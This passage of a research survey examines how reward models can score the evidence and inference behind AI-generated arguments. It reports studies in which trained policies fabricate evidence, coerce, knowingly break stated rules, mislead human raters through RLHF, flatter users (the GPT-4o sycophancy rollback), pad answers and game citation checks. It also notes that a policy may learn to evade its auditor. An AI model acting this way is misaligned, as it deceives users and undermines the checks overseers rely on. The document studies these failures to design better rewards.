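| Training to detect fabrication | Almost no change after 100 steps | Detection became nearly perfect |

The effects of instructions and examples did not last because the reward still favoured breaking the rules. In some games, the policy correctly listed what was forbidden in its reasoning, then did it anyway in its argument. Penalties worked much better but made the policy considerably less persuasive. When belief shift was the only reward and the prompt contained no rules, the shift had grown by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Combining rules, imitation and penalties produced a balance between persuasion and restraint comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini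 and GPT-5.5, which are far stronger models.

Penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because the penalty depends on whether a strategy appears in a game, not on how often. A prosecutor that invents one witness loses 0.3 and can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each false claim might work better, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

The detection result matters most for the design of an evidence-aware reward model, because it shows that a check on the evidence has to affect the score. The team added a second training task in which the policy judged whether claims about a case were true. The examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and the policies' own fabrications. Afterwards the policy recognised almost every fabricated claim in a test set, yet it used about as many misaligned strategies as before.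 Conversely, training with penalties made policies behave better without making them much better at detection. Teaching the policy to tell true claims from false ones didn't change its reward, so it was still rewarded for false claims that swayed the juror.

A policy could avoid all 11 misaligned strategies and still argue badly. The list of acceptable strategies includes anchoring, time pressure and presenting information that confirms what the listener already believes, none of which adds support for a conclusion. Answer P would pass the audit if its accident figure was real.

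The same language model served as juror and auditor, and its audits supplied both the penalties and the final measurements. A policy trained against an auditor may learn to evade it, which would make the measured improvement too large. Graduate students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, some of them from penalised policies, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. But they could see the verdicts while judging, and none of the games came from the policies trained on belief shift alone, which produced most of the fabrication. The trade-offs looked similar with a different model as juror and with a larger Qwen model as prosecutor. The experiment had no human jurors and no opposing critic to argue for the defence.

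### Learning to look correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They distinguish between an answer's correctness, a human rater's verdict on it, and the training reward, which imitates that verdict and is easier to obtain. Raising the training reward could improve the human verdict without improving correctness.

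The main task used questions about long passages, each with one right and one wrong answer. A policy based on Llama 2 chose an answer and argued for it. In one version, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and in another, on people's judgements of arguments about questions of this kind. The team also trained a policy to write programs. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

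People then judged answers from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

Approval rose by 9.4 points with the Chatbot Arena reward, 6.0 with the other reading reward and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely changed. After training, the rate at which readers accepted wrong answers rose from 47% to 70% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 41% to 65% with the other. Programmers' acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers wrote slightly more tests for the trained policy, so the raters were not putting in less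 effort.

Training changed both the evidence and the reasoning in the policy's arguments. The starting policy often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant when it defended a wrong answer, but after training it stayed consistent and fabricated evidence that sounded plausible. The trained policy supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and one rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, answers improved and the policy misled people far less often.

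### The dispute over the missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts review of the experiment's code, argues that the setup left the policy little to learn except how to sound right. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they could not reliably reward correctness. The policy received only the opening of each passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, about 86–88% of these openings did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the reviewers reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

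The reviewers then repaired the version that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from access to the text.

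Wen and colleagues replied that they had restricted the information on purpose. They argued that people who must judge an answer quickly cannot check a long document either, and that judges in earlier debate experiments had also worked without the full passage. They added that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. The reviewers responded that the original paper never mentions this choice, and that the judges in the debate experiments had other help in deciding which arguments were correct.

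The paper set out to show that misleading behaviour emerges from standard training, and on that point the reviewers have the better case. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would normally let the policy and the reward model read it. But the reviewers repaired only one of three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers after the repair. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions.

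Despite the flaws, Wen and colleagues' human results are informative about rewards that score an argument without its source. The raters had the passage, but they were still more likely to accept wrong answers from a policy whose reward model had never received it. Lang and colleagues' formal model predicts this kind of problem when a rater sees only part of what happened.

The repaired experiment is encouraging, but it does not show that plain approval is enough once the scorer has the source, because the new reward model was already partly evidence-aware. Its instructions told it to decide whether the answer was correct, and labelled each quotation by whether it matched the passage word for word.

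### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

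A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main reward scores Q, which questions the speed-limit claim, 0.4 above P, while the reward from user feedback scores P 0.6 above Q. Q leads by 0.10 if user feedback makes up 30% of the total, but P leads by 0.10 if it makes up 50%. Training then pushes towards agreement instead of correction, and harder optimisation magnifies even this small lead.

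OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The update did well on the standard tests, and no test that could block a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measured much the same reaction that the new reward had encouraged.

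In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when users come to regret the flattery. It will do less for users who never find out they were wrong. Someone who credits the new speed limit with the whole fall in accidents, for example, may never have reason to reconsider.

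It is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no measurements that separate their effects. The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asked also does the rating, but cannot confirm it. OpenAI considers thumbs data often useful in training, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

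### How users rate agreeable advice

Controlled experiments can separate agreement from the other changes in an update like OpenAI's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice about things users had done. Eleven leading models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. The 49% is relative, so if people affirmed 40% of the actions, the models would affirm about 60%.

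The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o accepted the missing bins as an excuse. It praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. Yet they rated its responses higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects held across a broad population, so a developer could not avoid the problem just by excluding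 ratings from a few impressionable users.

An exploratory analysis in the preprint may explain the reduced willingness to make amends. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. P similarly leaves out the accident figures from other cities. In both cases, the user gets a more comfortable answer that omits a relevant consideration, and they aren't told about the omission.

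Cheng and colleagues did not train a policy on these ratings, so their experiments show which model a reward for satisfaction would have favoured, but not how far training would have changed it. Personal conflicts also rarely have a verifiable right answer, so high ratings for the sycophantic model do not prove that people preferred the weaker argument. A developer could still mistake sycophancy for progress, because if participants behaved as they said they would, the more sycophantic model would do better in an A/B test on both user ratings and return visits.

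## Scoring the evidence: checking premises and sources

A user who enjoys reading answer P has little reason to look up accident figures for other cities, so a developer who wants the reward to depend on evidence has to automate that work. The scoring system splits the answer into claims, identifies its unstated premises, fetches sources, tests whether each source supports its claim, rates the source's quality, and combines the results into one number. Most systems used in training do only some of these steps.

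### Finding the premises

P makes three claims: the city lowered its limit, accidents fell by 20%, and the lower limit caused the fall. In *Thomson* (2026), which describes rewards for models that write research reports, the system makes a list like this once per report, and every reward that concerns claims reuses it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a basic score for such a list:

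precision = number of true claims / number of claims

P's precision is 2/3 if the checker rejects the causal claim. But a flat list of claims omits the argument's structure. In P, the first two claims serve as reasons for the third, and they support it only when combined with an unstated premise.

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recovers such premises from peer reviews of AI papers. A language model rewrites a reviewer's criticism as a list of premises and a conclusion, then translates them into formal logic. A solver (an ordinary program, not a language model) checks whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again. Once the argument is valid, the model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether they still represent what the reviewer meant. If they don't, it uses its explanation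 to try again, up to a limit of ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly failed without the two checks, but with them every reconstruction was valid, and people gave the reconstructions an average of 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness.

The solver would reject P's argument until the model added a premise like "nothing else happened that would have reduced accidents this much". The flaw in P's inference then becomes a premise that can be checked against evidence, and Q's figures for other cities count against it. Requiring validity can also distort an argument. Someone who says only that the fall makes it *more likely* that the limit works hasn't claimed that nothing else happened. If the faithfulness check misses this, the system will penalise a modest argument for a sweeping premise that its author never held.

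To test automatic scoring, Ryu and colleagues had 15 graduate students spend 244 hours rating 657 points from reviews of 40 papers, along with 1,748 reconstructed premises. The students judged 15.2% of the criticisms to be wrong or to rest on a wrong premise. They did not agree closely, and their median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Ryu and colleagues then tested how well eight language models from 2024 and 2025 could detect the misinformed points, a category that also includes questions the paper already answers. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.48.

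The models did worst on assertions made without reasons, where two of them scored zero. Many of these assertions were value judgements or contained nothing to check. On arguments, Claude Sonnet 4's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.49 when it could also read the authors' reply to the review, even though the authors are an interested party.

### Looking things up

In an early attempt to give a reward model access to sources, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built Themis, which can call seven tools, including a calculator, a weather service and Google search. Before it scores an answer, Themis writes down whether it needs a tool, calls the tool, reads the result and writes a short rationale. Its training loss has two parts:

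loss = ranking loss + loss on the tool calls, tool results and rationale

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one. The second part teaches the model to reproduce worked examples of tool use.

A 7-billion-parameter language model trained as a reward model without tools picked the better answer 75.6% of the time. The same model trained to use all the tools picked it 93.3% of the time. The biggest gains came on questions that a single lookup can settle, with accuracy rising from 34% to 91% on translation and from 84% to 100% on weather. On questions that needed Google search, accuracy fell from 72% to 65%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the mixed sources of the training data, especially Reddit.

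They also tested whether the scores depended on the tool results. They took cases that Themis had judged correctly and changed the tool result, for example from sunny to raining, so that the right answer became the wrong one. Accuracy dropped only slightly, so the scores mostly followed the changed evidence. A reward model that uses evidence should behave this way, but this also means a bad search result would mislead it. Of the policies the team trained, people preferred the answers of the one trained with Themis in all four kinds of task tested.

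Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, keep an ordinary approval-trained reward model and add the results of separate checks:

r(x, y) = λ × approval score + Σ wᵢ × aᵢ(x, y)

Each aᵢ is the result of one check, and the team set all the weights to 1. One check covers facts and another covers explicit instructions such as length limits. To save on searches, the factual check is limited to points on which two answers differ. P and Q agree on the 20% fall, so the check would focus on the causal claim and Q's 18% figure.

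The approval-trained model alone averaged 56.5% across three benchmarks, and adding checks by GPT-4o mini raised this to 72.5%. On the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. When the team replaced the step-by-step factual check with a single score from the same language model, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

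Using a search engine lowered the system's average to 70.3%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results were noisy or irrelevant. Their best version therefore compares claims with the knowledge stored in a language model, which may work for well-known facts but is no use for a city's latest accident figures.

The team also used a lighter version of the system to choose training pairs for a policy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the policy scored 54.8% before this training, 51.6% after training on pairs chosen by the approval model alone, and 55.3% after training on pairs chosen with the checks included. The checks therefore gained 3.7 points over the approval model alone, mostly by preventing a loss. On TruthfulQA, the scores were 39.5%, 44.4% and 48.5%, in the same order.

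Adding the scores together also allows a large enough lead on approval to outweigh a failed check.

### Rewarding evidence from a supplied text

A gated reward avoids this trade, because the policy can earn the later parts only after passing the earlier ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used one to train a policy that answers questions from retrieved passages. The policy must either quote its evidence and answer, or warn that the passages aren't sufficient. Its reward is

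- 0 if the output has the wrong format
- 0.5 if the format is right but the policy misjudges whether the evidence is sufficient
- 1.5 if it correctly warns that the evidence is insufficient
- 1.5 + α × (evidence overlap) + β × (answer overlap) if it correctly treats the evidence as sufficient

The overlaps measure how closely the policy's quotations and answer match the wording of the reference quotations and answer. To teach the difference between sufficient and insufficient evidence, the team included the key passages in half of the training examples and removed them from the other half, leaving passages on similar topics.

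The table gives accuracy for one small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions about research papers (QASPER) and questions that combine facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA). On unanswerable questions, only a warning counts as correct. ARENA is an earlier reinforcement learning method whose reward did not account for missing evidence.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
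|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Imitating reference answers | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

Overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 points on QASPER and 3.4 on HotpotQA compared with the untrained model. The policy's rate of flagging missing evidence changed more, and on QASPER the policy lost some correct answers as a result. ARENA's results show the effect of omitting a reward for doing so. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. With a Llama model, imitation did slightly better than GRACE on HotpotQA, so GRACE's advantage is not consistent.

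The rewards also determine how cautious the policy should be. Suppose the two overlaps add an expected 0.6 to the reward when the evidence is sufficient, and let p be the policy's estimate of the probability that it is sufficient. Treating the evidence as sufficient gives a higher average reward whenever p × 1.6 exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p is above about 0.38. The policy should therefore answer when p is between 0.38 and 0.5, even though the evidence is probably insufficient. A developer could make the policy more cautious by increasing the reward for correct warnings.

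Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, worked with much longer texts. Their policy copies out relevant passages word for word, reasons from them and then answers. The reward is

R = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × evidence quality + 0.6 × answer accuracy

A reward model rates the passages quoted in each answer from 1 to 5, judging all the answers in a group together, and the system rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. A correct answer with the worst evidence in its group, which may be a lucky guess, still gets 0.7, while one with the best evidence gets 1. A wrong answer with the best evidence gets 0.4.

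The baseline used the same algorithm but rewarded only the final answer. Adding the evidence reward raised the average score on eight benchmarks for three Qwen models, from 53.8 to 55.0, from 53.1 to 55.6 and from 59.2 to 63.1. Raising the reward's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 erased the third model's gain, returning its average to 59.2.

In a more direct test, three annotators read the quoted passages for 100 questions that both versions had answered correctly. They judged whether the passages alone gave sufficient and logically sound support for the answer. They said yes for 97.3% of the answers from the policy with the evidence reward and 92.6% of the baseline's. The gap is small because the baseline was already good at this, but the test comes close to measuring sufficiency and didn't rely on an LLM judge.

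The team's updates to its reward model could cause problems in longer training. Every 20 steps, they retrained it only on correct answers with good evidence scores and wrong answers with bad ones. This discards lucky guesses and mistakes made from good evidence, which are the cases that separate evidence quality from correctness. The model could gradually learn to predict whether an answer is right instead of scoring the evidence. In the experiment, though, its accuracy at picking the best evidence out of six candidates rose from 69% to 74%.

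### Citations in research reports

Long research reports contain many claims and rarely have a single correct answer, so developers often reward the citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts a reward from an earlier system called DR Tulu. An LLM judge gives each claim a recall score, for whether it has the citations it needs, and a precision score, for whether its citations are relevant. The claim's score is

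F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the citation reward is the average over all claims. A factual claim that needs a citation and has none gets a recall of 0, so its F1 is 0. A transition, summary or reasoning step needs no citation and gets full marks.

That last rule leaves a large gap because the reward checks the evidence for the premises but not the inference drawn from them. Suppose P cites police records for the 20% fall and adds, "This proves that the new limit works." If the judge treats the second sentence as a reasoning step, both sentences score 1 and P gets a perfect citation reward. Q could score lower if its source covers only some of the cities it mentions.

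Selective citation is also hard to catch. One check in *Thomson* compares each claim only with the sources cited in the same paragraph, then averages the results over all claims. This takes little compute, but a report can pass by citing only sources that agree with it. *Thomson* also compares the report's claims with each other, which may expose contradictions but can't reveal a study the report never mentions.

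Penalising omissions requires a list of what the answer should have included. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* defines recall as the share of all relevant, correct facts that appear in the answer. Nobody has that complete list for an open question, so the method uses verified facts that the starting model could already state. It can penalise the policy for leaving out one of those facts, but not for failing to discover the accident trend in other cities. A separate search for evidence *against* the conclusion would be more useful for catching that kind of omission.

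Other designs target particular kinds of cheating. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, and penalizes answers with more than 3.5 citations per source. *ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a model a passage from a published paper and rewards it for finding the source the author cited. The model must choose a paper it has retrieved from an index, so it can't invent one. But authors sometimes cite a famous paper when a less famous one supports the claim better, and this reward would teach the model to do the same.

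*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses search agents that reach the right answer by a shortcut or with invented facts. It adds a reward for well-cited, connected evidence only when the final answer is correct. According to the paper, this discouraged shortcuts and improved open-ended research reports, although the training questions had short, known answers. A developer can't apply the correctness condition directly to the speed-limit question, which has no known answer.

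### Support, truth and the quality of a study

Suppose the city council publishes a press release stating that the new limit cut accidents by a fifth. This text supports P's causal claim, so the claim passes a citation check, but it may still be false. Even if the accident figures are accurate, comparing one year with the next is a poor way to find out what caused the change.

A developer could try to teach a reward model truth directly, using statements labelled true or false. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained language models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, covering everyday facts, science, Wikipedia and common misconceptions, then used them to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements matched by topic.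 Unexpectedly, left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data, and larger models usually leaned further left. The problem isn't specific to truth labels, since three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the political lean. The first was political content in the training data. Such content was rare, at about 2% in one collection and under 1% in the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was style, since words such as "not" might be more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A very simple model trained only on short word sequences reproduced the lean for one of the four collections, so style may explain that case but not most of the others. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned associations with politicised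 topics before this training began.

The political statements themselves may partly explain the lean. Many mix facts with values, so a higher score for a left-leaning statement about climate change could reflect better factual support. That is harder to argue for labour unions, where the truth-trained models leaned furthest left. On taxation and the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher. A language model also wrote all the pairs and may have expressed one side more convincingly. A better test would use pairs of arguments whose factual claims were equally well supported. Checking claims against sources would make a lean easier to find because people could inspect the sources, but a biased choice of sources could also introduce one.

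Grading the quality of a study takes another kind of judgement. Medical reviewers often use the GRADE framework, which *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025) describes in its plan for a review. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high quality, and reviewers downgrade it for risk of bias, inconsistent results or imprecision. Evidence from studies without randomisation starts lower. P's evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one city, so it would start low, and confounding would be a concern. For example, the city may have lowered the limit after an unusually bad year, in which case accidents would probably have fallen anyway.

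The size of the sample matters too. Suppose accidents fell from 50 to 40. A drop at least that large would happen by chance about 15% of the time if the underlying risk hadn't changed. Chance couldn't plausibly explain a fall from 5,000 to 4,000, but a citation check wouldn't distinguish between the two because both are falls of 20%.

Rewards that grade premises and sources seem to be rare, and the closest designs come from medicine. *Med-R³* (2025), which trains medical models with reinforcement learning, uses a prompt to sort each retrieved document into one of six levels. Meta-analyses and systematic reviews are at the top, followed by randomised trials, and expert opinion is at the bottom. The levels depend only on the type of study, so a badly run randomised trial outranks a careful cohort study, which follows groups of people over time.

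*Brain AI Scientist* (2026) describes a psychiatry research system that prompts a language model to rate each study's risk of bias, imprecision and directness, and uses those ratings to rank evidence. The model judges from a summary of the study, so a paper that doesn't mention its confounders could look better than one that discusses them. The model is also asked to assess inconsistency and publication bias, which are hard to judge from a single study. A developer would need to compare such ratings with experts' ratings before using them as a reward.

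### Combining the results

Suppose an argument has three premises, and the checks give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 of being true. The final score depends heavily on how the system combines these probabilities.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30) / 3 | 0.72 |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Weakest link | Smallest of the three | 0.30 |

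Averaging the probabilities that each claim is true gives the expected share of true claims. This is the right score when the claims don't depend on each other, as in a list of facts about a city, because one false item doesn't undermine the others. It is badly wrong for an argument that needs all three of its premises, because two good premises can't make up for a third that is probably false.

The product is correct when the conclusion needs every premise and the premises are independent. The weakest link is correct when the other premises are sure to be true whenever the weakest one is. If nobody knows how the premises depend on each other, the probability that all three are true lies somewhere between 0.15 (the sum of their probabilities minus 2) and 0.30, so the weakest link gives the highest possible estimate. None of these rules suits an argument in which each premise is enough on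 its own to establish the conclusion. For that kind of argument, the probability that at least one premise is true is over 0.99 if the premises are independent. Scores computed from a graph of arguments can represent more complicated cases.

Ryu and colleagues tried two rules for combining premise scores. The first, logical conjunction, treats a premise as true if it scores at least 3 out of 5, and rejects the argument if any premise is false. This is the right rule for their reconstructions, which need every premise, but one mistake by the checker can cause a good argument to be rejected. Their arguments have about four premises each. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true premises, and its errors are independent, a sound argument with four premises passes only 66% of the time. They therefore also tried a weighted average, in which trivially true premises have no weight.

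With conjunction, GPT-5's F1 against the human labels was 0.48, compared with 0.22 when people and the model each rated the whole criticism at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.47. Some of this gain may arise because conjunction labels more arguments as misinformed, which tends to make a high F1 easier to reach. But agreement on the weighted average, measured with a statistic that corrects for chance, was also higher than agreement on whole criticisms. These results support checking premises separately, but they don't settle which rule is better because the team used a different measure for each.

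A policy can also exploit each rule. With the product or the weakest link, it can raise its score by leaving a doubtful premise unstated, which is another reason to reconstruct missing premises. With the average, it can pad the answer. Adding five trivial but certain claims to the three premises raises the average from 0.72 to 0.89 without improving the argument.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports padding during training. When policies were rewarded for factual accuracy but not relevance, they added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In one version, the trained policy's answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the starting model's. After the team added a relevance reward, the policy won 54.4%, and its precision was still 23.1 points higher than the starting model's. When the team gave much more weight to the amount of detail, the win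 rate fell to 45.7%, so the relevance reward reduced the padding without removing the incentive for it.

Rewards based on rubrics usually measure coverage, the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the answer meets. This encourages padding, as Wang and colleagues' first reward for critiques did. To counter this, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also measures the share of the answer's statements that are both correct and necessary, and takes a weighted harmonic mean of the two shares.

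This still relies on a judge that can tell whether an answer meets a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that LLM judges sometimes give high scores for information that isn't in the answer, and may keep giving them after researchers delete the relevant text. If a rubric for the speed-limit question required a comparison with other cities, such a judge might give P credit for a comparison it doesn't make. In *MetaRubric*'s analyses, correcting a single mistaken award could move an answer from above its group's average to below it, so that training discouraged the answer instead of reinforcing it.

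## Scoring the inference: validity, relevance and counterarguments

P's facts about the new limit and the 20% fall in accidents can pass every source check without establishing that the limit caused the fall. A developer therefore also needs to score the step from premises to conclusion.

Researchers have tried two main ways to score an inference. One is to translate the argument into formal logic and have a program test whether the conclusion follows. The other is to lay the argument out as a graph of supporting and attacking reasons and calculate the conclusion's strength from them.

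### Testing whether a conclusion follows

A solver tests an inference by searching for a counterexample. It takes the premises, adds the denial of the conclusion, and looks for a situation in which all these statements are true. If there is none, the inference is valid. Suppose the premises are that all managers have access to a building and that Alex isn't a manager. It doesn't follow that Alex has no access, because Alex could be an engineer, and engineers could have access too.

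Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, turned such tests into a reward. Under their method, PRoSFI, a 7-billion-parameter policy writes each step of its reasoning in English and also as a short formal record. The record contains the step's conclusion, the logical rule it applies, and the premises or earlier steps it relies on. A prover checks each record separately, and the reward is

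- 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but at least one step fails
- 0.1 if the format is right but the answer is wrong
- 0 otherwise

The problems came from ProverQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. On the hard ones, the untrained policy answered 46% correctly, but only 9% of its responses combined a correct answer with valid reasoning. Training on the final answer alone raised these figures to 91% and 22%. With PRoSFI they were 93% and 76%, so checking the steps greatly improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. An LLM judge decided whether the reasoning was valid, so the 22% and 76% are less certain than the accuracy figures.

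The short records matter because small models are bad at writing full proofs. When Chen and colleagues had the policy write complete proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, it earned the full reward on only 14% of the hard problems. But the records may omit parts of the English reasoning, so a response can earn the full reward and still contain an unsound step. Under heavy optimisation, a policy could learn to leave doubtful steps out of the records.

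### Valid steps that contribute nothing

A policy can also produce valid steps that don't advance its argument. For example, "The new limit either worked or it didn't" is true whatever the accident figures are. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore counts a valid step as novel if it isn't a tautology like this one, doesn't restate a premise, and doesn't already follow from the steps accepted before it. The test has to use the earlier steps because every valid conclusion follows from the premises.

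Even a novel deduction may have no bearing on the answer. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, address this by tracing which steps led to the answer. Each step lists the premises and earlier steps it uses, and a solver checks it. Later steps can't use the conclusion of a step that fails. Once the policy has answered, the system follows these references back from the answer to the premises. Every step is rewarded for its own validity, but only steps on this path share the credit for a correct answer.

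Zhang and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn to see what it contributed. For the weaker of two policies, accuracy on the hard ProverQA problems was 44.9% with the full reward, 41.4% without the tracing and 37.9% without the step checks. The stronger policy scored 90–93% in every version, but its reasoning passed a strict check of the logical rules 90% of the time with the full reward, 86% without the tracing and 58% without the step checks.

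Relevance in this system means that the proof uses the premise. This is a much narrower test than whether the premise changes how likely the conclusion is. Q's figures for other cities count against the conclusion that the new limit caused the fall, so they would never appear in the trail of a proof for it, and the policy would lose no credit by leaving them out.

### Errors in translation

ProverQA supplies its premises in formal notation, but ordinary arguments have to be translated first. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this succeeds. Lean initially accepted 58.0% of the translations and 42.3% of the proofs. After repeated repairs guided by its error messages, it accepted 99.6% and 76.4% respectively. When no proof succeeds, the system falls back on the policy's unverified judgement. The study kept only problems whose translations had passed Lean's checks,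 so success on everyday prose would probably be lower.

Translation also accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. Giving an 8-billion-parameter model the formal versions of the problems raised its average from 80.7% to 90.0%. Training on correct answers then raised it to 92.7%, but training on random rewards raised it to 91.9%. The policy in *VeriLogic* generates separate arguments that a claim is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it. Rewarding each argument on its own merits raised accuracy further, to 93.7%. Lean checks proofs only for the first two arguments, so the third, which the speed-limit claim needs, gets no proof check.

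Lean can accept a translation that has the wrong meaning. Suppose P's reasoning depends on the premise that if the limit works, accidents fall, but the translator reverses it to "if accidents fall, the limit works." The conclusion now follows from the 20% fall, and the solver correctly classifies the inference as valid. The bad argument gets full marks because of a translation error that the solver cannot detect.

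Some translation errors don't change the solver's verdict. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared 950 model-written translations with reference versions, using a solver to test whether each version implied the other. In 260 cases the translation gave the expected verdict but wasn't equivalent to the reference. The set excluded translations that the solver couldn't process, so this result isn't an estimate of how common such errors are.

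Singh and colleagues then trained a language model to detect these errors from the English text and the translation. Given a random pair of translations, one faithful and one unfaithful, it scored the faithful one higher 96% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. This fell to 83% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems annotated by people, and to 64% on LogicNLI, another set. On contested translations, the detector was far better at predicting whether a translation was equivalent to the reference than whether a panel of language models thought it captured the English. Judging what the English means is harder, and it matters more because most everyday arguments have no reference translation.

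### Belief bias

A developer could avoid translation by asking people or an LLM judge whether an argument is valid. Their answers may suffer from belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Consider two arguments:

- Every measure that prevents accidents slows traffic. The new limit slows traffic. Therefore, the new limit prevents accidents.
- Every measure that slows traffic causes accidents. The new limit slows traffic. Therefore, the new limit causes accidents.

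The first argument has a plausible conclusion but is invalid, because its premises allow for measures that slow traffic without preventing accidents. The second is valid, although its first premise is absurd.

In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people to judge syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) in which validity and the believability of the conclusion varied separately. People were more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable, and more likely to reject a valid one if its conclusion was not. A reward model trained on such judgements could learn this bias along with the logic. It would then give P a higher score if raters already thought that lower limits prevent accidents.

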